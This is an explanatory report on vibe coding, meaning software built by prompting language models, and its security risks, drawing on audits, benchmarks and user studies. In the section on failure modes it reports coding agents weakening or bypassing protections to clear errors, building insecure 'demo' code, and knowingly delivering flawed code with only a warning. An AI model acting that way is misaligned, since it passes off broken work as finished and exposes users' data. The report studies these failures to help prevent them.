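# Vibe coding: software built by prompting language models, and the risks to critical infrastructure

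## What vibe coding is and who does it

Vibe coding is building software by prompting a language model in ordinary words and accepting the code it produces with little or no reading. The term dates from early 2025, when it described a skilled programmer working on weekend projects for fun. By late 2026, people with no programming background were using it to build online shops, inventory systems and staff records, and some professionals had stopped reading much of the code they released under their own names.

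Such code is a concern when it reaches critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and payments. A waterworks, for example, runs its billing on ordinary office computers and its pumps on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are rugged industrial computers that read sensors and drive motors, valves and other equipment. If a PLC controls the chlorine dose, its program is also safety-critical software, meaning its failure can injure or kill people. Bad code in the billing system can still do harm, for instance by leaking customers' records, but it fails differently and needs different checks.

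Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had also led AI work at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. Simon Willison's *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) reproduces the post in full. Karpathy described dictating requests to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. He asked for trivial changes, such as halving the padding on a sidebar, because he was too lazy to find the right line himself. He accepted every change without reading the diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He judged all this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A year later, in a post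 that TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reprints, he called the coinage a "shower of thoughts throwaway tweet".

The term soon spread beyond its original meaning. Within weeks, Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on AI coding tools, complained that people used it for any code written with AI help. He wanted to keep it for code that nobody reviews. If a person had read the code, tested it thoroughly and could explain it to someone else, he counted that as software development, whatever part the model had played. In May, in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what “vibe coding” means* (2025), he objected to two forthcoming books, one with "production-grade software" in its subtitle.

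He has mostly lost that argument. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Newcastle University, defines vibe coding broadly as any development in which natural language is the main interface and AI systems do a growing share of the work, however much a human checks. *Agentic Engineering* (2026) calls it a "suitcase term" that now covers everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined workflow. Karpathy has meanwhile narrowed the term again by calling the professional version "agentic engineering". In a talk quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while agentic engineering is about "preserving the quality bar" of professional software. Some sellers would rather drop the term. Anton Osika, the head of the app-building company Lovable, says AI-built apps are "way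 past vibes", as Constantin (2026) reports in *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika*.

The narrow sense is more useful for judging risk because it identifies the missing step, which is code review. A statistic collected under the broad sense may include code that an engineer checked line by line. The boundary between the two senses can shift, though. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison himself admits that he no longer reviews every line his tools write, even for production.

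### One session, step by step

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants patients to book appointments online. She opens an app builder such as Lovable or Replit and types a paragraph asking for a calendar for three doctors, with half-hour slots and an email reminder the day before each appointment. The app builder generates the code, which she may never see.

Her paragraph goes first to the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks. The harness assembles the model's input from her request, the conversation so far, any instruction files, and whichever existing files look relevant, since a large project will not fit in full. The model then plans the work and writes files that define the pages for patients, a database table for appointments, and rules about who may read that table. Together, all this source code is the codebase. A repository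 stores the codebase and its history, and each recorded change is a commit.

Next the harness runs the program, which might fail because a software package is missing. In Karpathy's account, the human passed the error message back to the model. Current tools do this automatically. Jha and colleagues describe a loop in which the system feeds error messages and failing tests back into the model's input, and the model revises and tries again, perhaps many times before the person sees anything. A language model that works this way, reading and editing files, running commands and testing its own work in repeated steps, is a coding agent. According to *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (2026), the defining feature of a coding agent is that it can execute code as well as generate it.

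The manager tries a booking and sees that the week starts on Sunday. She asks the agent to change it to Monday, and it does. Then she presses a button to publish the application, which opens it to anyone on the internet. She has checked everything that appeared on her screen, but the rule that determines whether one patient can read another's appointments never appeared there. Kemper's main criticism of vibe coding in *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025) is that all quality control happens through further prompts, with none of the usual code analysis or testing.

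How much a person approves along the way depends on the setup. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels. At level 0 the tool completes a line and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. At level 5 the agent starts maintenance work on its own, and people set only the policies it works under. They single out levels 3 and 4. From level 3 the agent runs commands instead of only proposing edits, so a mistake can damage the machine it works on. From level 4 the person approves only the finished result, so a flaw can get into shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent can be used at level 2 in one office and level 4 in another. The clinic manager is at about level 4 from her first prompt, probably without realizing that she chose it.

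### Who wrote the code, and who could judge it

The term "vibe coding" conflates how much of the code the AI wrote with whether the person who accepted it could tell good code from bad.

Researchers can measure AI authorship fairly well. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a repository. They found 74,800 candidates and filtered out trivial, enormous and undocumented projects. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 applications. They chose 90% because repositories below that threshold still contained a meaningful amount of human logic.

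It is a reasonable cut-off, but the builder's skill does not enter into it. A senior engineer who read every line before letting the agent commit it could leave the same traces as someone who read nothing. The difference is easier to see with the clinic's booking system and staff rota laid out in a grid:

| | AI wrote a small part | AI wrote nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can judge the code** | A developer accepts a few suggested lines in a booking system she wrote herself | A developer has an agent build the booking system, then reads and tests the rules on who can see what |
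| **Cannot judge the code** | The clinic manager pastes one generated formula into the staff rota | The clinic manager publishes a generated booking system that holds patients' names and appointments |

The two cases on the right have the same authorship but quite different risks. The developer knows that access rules exist and where to look for them, but she may miss a fault because she is tired or trusts the agent when it is wrong. The manager lacks that knowledge, so she can check diligently and still not find the fault. Telling her to be more careful won't help, so the protection has to come from the platform, a reviewer, or a limit on what her application may hold. Even a small amount of generated code can cause harm. In the bottom-left case, one wrong formula can leave a night shift unstaffed.

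The bottom-right case is plausible. Deng and colleagues found a live healthcare provider platform that exposed a large amount of customer information, though its commit history doesn't show whether the builder could have spotted the problem.

A programmer's skill can vary between languages, which complicates the grid. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, vibe-coded a visualisation tool in Python for a hobby audio project because he knows little of the language. A second complication is that the ability to read code protects people only if they use it. Karpathy's original weekend project belongs in the top right of the grid, but while he wasn't reading the code, it was as unexamined as the manager's, although he, unlike her, could start reading it whenever he chose.

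### How far it has spread

Nearly all the adoption figures come from the companies that sell the tools. They are large, and they need some unpicking.

Lovable, a Swedish company whose product turns conversations into working applications, launched in November 2024. Its head of growth, Elena Verna, reported in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026) that it had 1.2 million new projects a week in November 2026, and that applications built there received more than a billion visits a month. That is about 170,000 new projects a day, up from the roughly 100,000 Lovable reported early in the year. In *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), the company reported a total of more than 60 million projects by August. A project is not necessarily a program that anybody uses, and the same announcement includes a new feature for cleaning up abandoned apps.

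Replit, an American competitor, had 50 million users in March 2026, including students, teachers and engineers, according to Bowden (2026), *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*. In November its engineers wrote of "hundreds of millions of projects" in *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (2026). Both figures come from the company. Replit dates from 2016 and released its coding agent only in 2024, so an unknown share of those accounts and projects belongs to people who typed their own code.

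Both companies also advertise their reach into the Fortune 500, the largest American firms by revenue. Lovable says employees at nearly two-thirds of them use its tool, and Data Phoenix's *Replit launches Agent 4* gives 85% for Replit. A few users per firm could be enough to produce such figures. Lovable's co-founder Fabian Hedin said in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'* (Constantin, 2026) that staff had often found the tool themselves, which suggests that its use in many firms began before anyone responsible for security had approved it.

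The best available source on who these people are is again a seller. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) combines usage data with a user survey and puts 80% of its builders in non-technical roles. Nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields that include education, finance and healthcare. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, notes that the data are self-reported and unaudited. The roles are also self-described, and a job title is a poor guide to whether someone can read code. Founders and designers are among the fastest-growing groups on the platform, and some of them can program. The share of builders who could not judge the software they publish is probably below 80%, but I don't expect it to be small.

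They mostly build everyday business software, such as internal tools, customer databases, and inventory and HR systems. Activity peaks during working hours. Lovable's August announcement describes Nursa, an American company whose head of product built a product for nursing schools in a weekend. Nursa has since given Lovable to more than 200 employees and is replacing ten purchased systems with ones its teams write themselves. Replit (2026) describes HR departments building onboarding tools and finance teams replacing spreadsheets with live dashboards. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, goes further and pitches Replit to designers and support staff who want to change their company's core product. The vendors chose these examples for their marketing because they went well.

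In a rare count from outside the two companies, Deng and colleagues found that 984 of the 8,695 web applications they collected, or 11.32%, were live and open to the public. Their filters favoured documented projects of some size, so the percentage can't simply be applied to Lovable's total. But even if only one project in a hundred went live, Verna's rate would mean 12,000 new public applications a week from Lovable alone.

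### What people gain from it

The most obvious benefit is the low price. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Replit's paid plans cost $20 or $100 a month, and that since August subscribers have been able to run simple tasks without using up their allowance. At that price, a prototype is worth making just to find out whether the idea is any good. Willison cites Jenny Wen, a design leader at Anthropic, who says companies plan designs so carefully because engineers might otherwise spend three months building the wrong thing. When a build takes far less time, a team can risk a wrong guess. Even if the clinic manager never publishes what she builds, she can give a professional developer a working sketch of what she wants.

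Vibe coding also produces software that no developer would otherwise have written, because companies rarely find it worthwhile to build a program for one person or for the eleven staff of one clinic. Willison argues that people shouldn't need a computer science degree to automate the tedious parts of their lives, and he would be delighted if vibe coding let millions more of them build their own tools. Many of these people would otherwise use a messy spreadsheet or nothing at all, so it would be unfair to compare their tools with the work of a professional team.

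Willison is enthusiastic about vibe coding until it involves other people's information. He accepts it for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its maker, but calls vibe coding software for others "grossly irresponsible". He recommends that beginners use a sandbox, a closed space in which code can do little damage. His example is Claude Artifacts, an Anthropic feature that runs generated programs in a locked-down frame and blocks their requests to other sites. The clinic's booking system could not run there, since it has to store patients' details and send them reminders.

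## How security flaws get into software built by prompting

The clinic manager never asked the agent to stop one patient from reading another's appointments, because few people would think they needed to. If the agent leaves that protection out, the calendar still works as she wanted, but the application has a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone read, change or disrupt what they should not. In the spring of 2025, a fault of this kind turned up in well over a hundred applications at once.

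### A missing rule in 170 applications

In a conventional web application, a server queries the database and returns only the records that the visitor may see. Lovable's applications ran mainly in the visitor's browser, which queried the database directly through a hosting service called Supabase. The browser used a key that Supabase makes public by design, so protecting the data depended on row-level security, which is database rules about who may read or change each row. Without those rules, a visitor can open the browser's network tools, copy a request that fetches one record, and edit it to fetch the whole table.

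In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes doing this in March 2025 to Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He got the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same edit on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase. It worked at 303 database addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). Some returned phone numbers, payment details or the owners' keys to paid services. The script never logged in or went past the home page, so the true number was probably higher.

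In May, Palmer went back to Linkable and found that row-level security now seemed to work for logged-in visitors. When he deleted the part of the request that identified him as logged in, the restrictions no longer applied. He could then add a record that marked his own account as paid, without paying. Lovable had by then released a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a table with a wrong rule would pass.

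Palmer worked for Replit, a direct competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account of how Lovable handled the matter. The flaw itself is better established, because an engineer at Palantir found it independently in April. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) lists it as "disputed" because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. Even if that argument is sound, it leaves the protection to customers who may never have heard of row-level security.

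### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues searched more broadly than Palmer, whose script looked for a single fault. They randomly selected 200 of the 984 live web applications in their collection of almost wholly AI-written projects and looked for every exploitable fault they could find.

The researchers ran four automated audits on each application, using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot with two sets of security instructions. This produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. They merged the duplicates and used the commit history to confirm that an AI had introduced each fault, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless probe against the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then judged each remaining case independently and kept the 1,186 flaws that both considered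 exploitable.

Two outside researchers checked for flaws the audits had missed by examining 20 of the repositories without seeing the audit results. They found nothing new, but with a sample this small, the miss rate could still be as high as roughly 15%. The automated audits found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application that people use for practice.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Allowing only for sampling error, the share among all 984 would be between about 86% and 94%. The median affected application had six vulnerabilities. The researchers rated 18.47% of the flaws critical and 47.30% high.

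Broken access control, where the application fails to check whether a person may see or do something, was the largest group, with 28.58% of the flaws. It affected 64% of the applications. The next largest groups were injection (16.78%), where text that a visitor types runs as a command, and authentication failures (14.84%), where the application doesn't properly establish who the visitor is.

Applications with more than 20,000 lines of code had 12.38 flaws on average, compared with 2.13 in those with 5,000 lines or fewer. The smallest applications had more flaws per thousand lines, however, with 0.85 against 0.22 in the largest. A builder therefore can't assume that a tool is safe because it is small. The median project in the full collection had 8,254 lines and took a little over eight days from first commit to last, which leaves hardly any time for a separate security review.

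The audit has no control group of comparable hand-written applications, and a search this thorough would probably find exploitable faults in many of those too. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, a non-profit that classifies web vulnerabilities, but warn that the two datasets differ too much in scope and method for a direct comparison. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in the OWASP data and 64% in the audit. The audit is therefore good evidence that most public, open-source applications of this sort can be attacked, but weak evidence that prompting made them less secure. It also covers only code on GitHub with traces of Claude Code or Lovable. The main findings held for each tool's applications separately, but a company's private staff database could be more or less secure.

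### Eight ways a flaw gets in

The study's account of how these flaws arose is the more useful part for anyone trying to prevent them. Two researchers read the vulnerable code, its comments and the commits that produced it, and separately described what had gone wrong in each case. They then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes, grouped under defects of memory, objective and knowledge.

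| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory (13.5%)** | Incomplete change propagation | The agent protects one part of the program and misses others | 110 | 9.3% |
| | Forgotten obligations | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it | 50 | 4.2% |
| **Objective (23.1%)** | Demo-oriented design | The agent builds something that only has to look as if it works | 174 | 14.7% |
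| | Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| **Knowledge (63.4%)** | Hidden security rules | The agent omits a protection that nobody asked for | 658 | 55.5% |
| | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% |
| | Hallucination | The agent relies on a security function or property that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
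| | Insecure instructions | The agent carries out an unsafe request faithfully | 9 | 0.8% |

**Memory.** One application had a login that never checked the password. When a visitor entered an email address and a password, the program looked up the account with that address and should then have compared the password with a stored one. But the database had no password field yet, so the agent left a note in the code to add the comparison later, followed by "For now, just log them in," and the next line logged the visitor in. Nobody came back to the note before the application went live. Anyone testing the page with their own email and password would get in and conclude that the login worked, but a stranger could also get in with the same email and any password. Flaws from forgotten tasks are uncommon, but 90% of them were rated critical or high, because the postponed task is often the security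 check itself.

In another application, the agent added an access check but didn't apply it to the program's 11 existing routes. A route is an address at which a program accepts a particular kind of request, such as one to transcribe a recording. The agent created a new group of routes and a check that rejected any request without a valid key, but it attached the check only to the new group. The older routes continued to accept requests from anyone. A reviewer who read only that commit might well have approved it, because the new code was sound and the fault lay in files the commit didn't touch. An agent can also make the reverse mistake by adding a route that bypasses a protection the rest of the program already has.

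An agent is prone to both mistakes because it sees only part of the project at a time. That part may not include a promise made last week, or an old route in a file that nobody has opened since.

Some flaws arise because the agent's objective is to get the feature working, even at the expense of its safety. One application kept users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with Base64, a way of rewriting data in other characters that anyone can reverse without a key. This was marked in a comment as being for a demo, but the application was public. In another case, the agent ran into an authentication error and cleared it by adding a second login route with the credentials written into the code. Karpathy's habit of pasting in error messages until they stop is dangerous because removing a check is often the quickest way to stop its errors.

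**Knowledge.** More than half of the flaws fall under hidden security rules. A program should scramble passwords before storing them, treat whatever a visitor types as suspect, and check permissions on the server, where the visitor can't tamper with the check. Users seldom ask for these protections, and their absence rarely shows on screen. In one example, the program wrote text from an outside service straight into a web page without neutralising any code in it, so an attacker could run their own script in a visitor's browser. The clinic's missing rule about appointments and the missing row rules in the Lovable applications would also fall in this group.

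The other three knowledge failures are rarer. One application exported its database to backup files and relied on the user to keep them out of the repository. The user published them on GitHub, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Another application called an encryption function that doesn't exist. Most invented functions crash the program and get fixed, but here the error handling caught the failure and the program kept storing secrets without effective encryption. In a third, the agent followed an instruction in the project's instruction file to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a place or two. This was meant to make the key safe to include in the public code. There may be more such cases than the nine found, since the researchers could identify them only where the bad instruction survived in the repository.

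The two researchers sorted the cases in much the same way before discussing them, with an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. This shows that the categories are usable, but it doesn't prove that they capture the real causes, because the researchers had the finished code and its history but not the original conversations. A missing permission check looks the same whether the agent didn't know it needed one or considered it and moved on. Some of the 752 flaws classed as "knowledge" may therefore be cases where the agent knew what was needed but didn't do it, and the study's own experiment gives a reason to think so.

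### Running the same request again

For the experiment, Deng and colleagues picked 70 of the flaws, covering every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. They restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, with its default harness and a short prompt of the kind a non-expert would write. Each of the seven other configurations changed one thing from the baseline. They ran every configuration three times on each flaw, for 210 runs per configuration and 1,680 in total.

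| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw returned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened harness, with standing security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt adds "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt adds "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Strongest model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weakest model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
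| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which flaws returned, even though the request named no particular danger. It worked especially well on hidden security rules, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. So the model could often supply protection that it had left out when asked casually. The hardened harness did about as well overall, but it didn't help with forgotten obligations, where the flaw returned in 6 of 21 runs either way.

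The result for the detailed prompt is surprising, because experienced engineers would advise a beginner to specify more. All the prompts asked for the same functions, and none mentioned the flaw. Deng and colleagues conclude from the records of the runs that the agent followed detailed technical instructions more literally, which left less room for its own judgement about security. An agent asked for "a login page" may choose a safe design. If the request lists the fields, the database calls and the response to each button, the agent may build exactly what is listed and leave out a permission check that the list omits. This explanation is plausible, but no separate experiment tested it. The result also does not show that detail itself is harmful. The detailed prompts covered everything except security, and a specification of who may read what could have had the opposite effect.

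The middle model did much better than the weakest, but the strongest brought no further improvement. The two stronger models, Terra and Sol, differed by only one run. This comparison covers one model family and 70 flaws, which is too little to support a general rule about larger models, but it is some evidence against simply waiting for the next release.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the agent reintroduced a flaw (20.7%), it had explicitly noted the risk while it worked. It still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

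Chance also affected the results. In 123 of the experiment's 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, the flaw appeared in some of the three identical runs but not in others. Two clinic managers could type the same request into the same tool and get software with different levels of protection.

The baseline rate of 25.7% is the chance that one known flaw returns, but a whole application has many places where a flaw could appear. If an application has six such places, each with an independent 25.7% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is about 83%. At the production prompt's rate of 11.0%, it is still about 50%. Real flaws aren't independent, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a large improvement in each place can still leave a substantial risk for the whole application. The experiment counted only the original flaw, and a run that avoided it could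 have introduced a different one.

### Benchmarks with hidden security tests

An audit can only examine software that people happened to build, whereas a benchmark gives every agent the same tasks. The benchmark then runs one set of hidden tests to check whether the code works and another to check whether an attack succeeds.

For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 features in open-source Python projects. A human programmer had once written each feature insecurely, and somebody had later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. The best combination of agent program and model, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them.

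Those models are now old, but Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, has tested newer ones on a 200-task version with extra safeguards against cheating. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with results up to the end of May 2026, the top scores were 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. The code editor Cursor reached both with GPT-5.5. With Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor had the same score for working code but only 11.2% for secure code. A user who checked only whether the code worked would not notice the difference.

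*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest and broadest test of whether models write secure code. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, with three tasks for each, in which an agent must fill in the missing function, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a large part of the project. Six leading models wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which did best on security, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of them. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One Qwen model helped draft the tasks and was also tested, though it finished in the middle of the field.

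The results differ sharply by type of weakness. The models did best on memory safety, such as not writing past the end of a reserved block of memory, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. Careful programmers routinely include checks against such errors, right next to the code that needs them. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7%, or one success in 144 attempts, for information exposure, where the program has to withhold data that a visitor shouldn't get. Nothing in the code shows which data is private, so somebody has to think about who will use the program and who might abuse it. Deng's hidden security rules require the same kind of thinking, so two very different methods point to the same weakness.

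In one attempt, the model Kimi-K3 worked carefully and still produced insecure code. Asked to rebuild a feature for importing files, it read eleven related files, wrote the code and ran 33 checks of its own, fixing a problem with corrupt archives along the way. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The way it read uploaded files let an attacker create any program object they chose. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer file reader for the same task and passed every test.

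Wu and colleagues also found that security stayed level or improved as tasks grew from the smallest, which had the most detailed specifications, to the largest, which had the loosest. This fits with the detailed prompt's poor results in Deng's experiment but doesn't cleanly confirm them, because the smallest tasks also placed the agent inside existing code whose structure made the original mistake more likely.

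They then added one sentence to every task asking for an implementation that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1. The reminder broke hardly any working code, whereas a year earlier Zhao and colleagues found that security hints reduced their agents' rate of working code by about seven points. But the code for most tasks was still insecure even with the reminder, and the rate of information exposure hardly changed.

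None of these percentages is an estimate for everyday code, because the researchers chose tasks with known security pitfalls, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard ones. The scores also don't show that agents are worse than people. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison by putting agents at the exact point in a project's history where a human programmer introduced a vulnerability. The best agent it tested solved 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++ correctly and securely. The original programmers' score on those tasks is zero, since each task was selected because a programmer had introduced a vulnerability there.

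In a study by Wu and colleagues, security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each model. They found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a famous open-source project's published code from memory, including the flaw. This problem matters less for the clinic's booking system, which has no published original to copy.

### Compared with code that people write

To learn whether prompting makes software less secure, we need to compare it with human-written code from similar projects, measured in the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing that comparison. It is a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, assembled at Stanford from more than 700 public repositories. The developers of these repositories had installed Entire, a tool that logs conversations with coding agents and records which lines of each commit came from the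 agent and which from the person.

Baumann and colleagues divide the sessions into three modes. In 25.0%, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining or debugging. In 33.9%, both contributed code. In the remaining 41.1%, which they call vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the months before September.

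This definition is based on who wrote the code, not whether anyone read it. Many of these users were paying attention. In Claude Code sessions, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar in all three modes.

To measure security, the researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known risky patterns, on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new ones. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, nearly four times the rate for human-only code (0.12). The rate for shared work was 0.15. Commits in every mode also fixed some existing vulnerabilities, but fewer than they introduced.

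This is a real comparison, which the audit lacks, but it is observational. Developers choose when to let an agent write everything, and they may do so mostly in new projects or quick experiments, where standards are lower whether a person or an agent writes the code. The published rates don't adjust for that. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and the rest come from people who adopted a new logging tool within months of its launch.

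The scanner's findings are also weak evidence. A single rule produced 33% of them. It flags build scripts that refer to an outside component by a label that the component's owner could later attach to different code. This is a real risk, though a milder one than a login without a password check, and if agents write more such scripts than people do, this rule could explain much of the difference. But a scanner that looks for risky patterns will tend to overlook missing permission checks, the main kind of flaw in the audit, so the true gap could be wider than the scanner measured.

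The rate for all modes together is 0.13, barely above the human-only figure. If that is a simple pooled rate, vibe-coded commits can have supplied only a few percent of the added lines, even though they came from 41.1% of the sessions. Human-only commits must then be far larger on average, and some of their added lines may be copied libraries or data files, which would lower the human-only rate without people having written safer code. On this evidence, it is more likely than not that these developers' vibe-coded commits were less secure than their other work, but the factor of four is too uncertain to apply to other settings.

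Neither SWE-chat nor Deng's audit measured what the builders knew. Baumann and colleagues sorted users into types, and the most common, even in vibe-coding sessions, was the "expert nitpicker" who keeps making precise corrections. But a language model assigned those labels from the transcripts. They describe how someone behaved in a session, which is at best a rough guide to whether that person would notice a missing access rule. To separate the effect of the builder's skill from that of the agent, researchers would have to give the same agent and the same brief to clinic managers and to professional developers, and then attack what each group built.

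## Why users without programming knowledge miss the faults

The clinic manager tried out the booking system and saw that its week started on the wrong day. She won't discover this way that a stranger can read her patients' appointments, because she only ever logs in as herself. If the nightly backup stopped running in March, she will see no change on her screen until she needs a backup. A calculator with the wrong safety limit displays its answer as neatly as one with the right limit. The last three faults are silent failures, in which a program does the wrong thing without showing an error message.

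Trying out a feature mostly tests whether the software does what it should. To test access rules, someone has to deliberately attempt something the software should refuse. Palmer found the open Lovable databases by editing a request in his browser, and few clinic managers know that such requests exist.

### What a professional team checks

A professional team usually applies four checks before software reaches the public: requirements, code review, tests and release approval. The manager can do parts of this alone.

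She can write good requirements for what she knows, and she may know better than any programmer that the receptionist needs patients' phone numbers but shouldn't see the reason for a visit. But she will probably leave out the hidden security rules that Deng and colleagues describe.

Code review, in which a second person reads each change, is not available to a user who can't program. The obvious substitute is to have the agent explain its code in plain language. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) reports a test of this with ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience of programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code to analyse a TV company's sales figures, and the participants read an explanation of its methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code. Each of the eight tasks carried a warning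 that the AI often made mistakes, and the three participants who were best at finding flaws earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and every participant missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Half the participants noticed. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, which are familiar to marketing people. Participants were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones. In a second survey, eight of nine people caught the single-price flaw when the explanation was split into separate steps, but this layout made little difference for most other flaws. The samples are small and the flaws were in data analysis, but a missing access rule is also an omission, and the manager would have no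 warning note or bonus to encourage her to keep checking.

Tests are more promising. The manager can create two patient accounts and try to open one patient's appointment from the other. She can also restore a backup to see whether it works. Neither test requires programming, but she has to think of them and repeat them after every change, because the agent may break something that worked before. Professionals automate such tests. She can ask the agent to write automated tests, but she can't tell whether they check anything important.

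Release approval means that someone other than the author decides whether the software is ready and has the authority to refuse it. At the clinic, the author also approves the software.

### Safety calculators for building sites

In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) measured silent failures where a wrong answer could injure someone. The Colorado State University study simulated people on American building sites who want a quick safety calculator. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 150 requests for tools for subjects such as scaffolds, trenches, crane loads and fall protection. Fifty requests imitated a safety manager who cites the regulations, fifty a rushed foreman who gives most of the facts in site slang ("I'm slammed"), and fifty a worker who leaves out numbers that the calculation needs.

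Uddin sent every request to Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 450 short Python programs in total. Uddin chose these models because workers were likely to encounter models like these in free consumer apps. Uddin ran each program in a sandbox, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether its logic followed the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

| Model | Programs that ran, of 150 | Ran with wrong safety logic | Silent failure rate |
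|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% |
| **All three** | **384** | **174** | **45.3%** |

Of the 240 programs that either failed to run or had wrong logic, nearly three-quarters ran normally. The other 66 failed to run, which would at least have warned the user. GPT-4o-Mini's programs ran most reliably but were also the most likely to have wrong logic when they ran, so a user who judged the models by whether their code ran would have chosen GPT-4o-Mini.

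In one case, the foreman persona wanted a phone tool to work out whether scaffold planks would break "with two guys on them". OSHA requires each part of a scaffold to hold its own weight plus at least four times the intended load. The generated program assumed two men of 180 pounds each and a plank that could hold 500 pounds. Leaving aside the plank's own weight, the calculation should have been:

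- Intended load: 2 × 180 = 360 pounds
- Required strength: 4 × 360 = 1,440 pounds
- Actual strength: 500 pounds, so the plank fails

The program left out the factor of four. It compared 360 with 500 and reported that the planks were safe for two people. The rule allows a 500-pound plank to carry only 500 ÷ 4 = 125 pounds, less than one of the men weighs. A foreman who knows the rule could catch this without reading any code, by working one case by hand and comparing the answers. Someone who read only the last line of the program's output would have no reason to doubt it.

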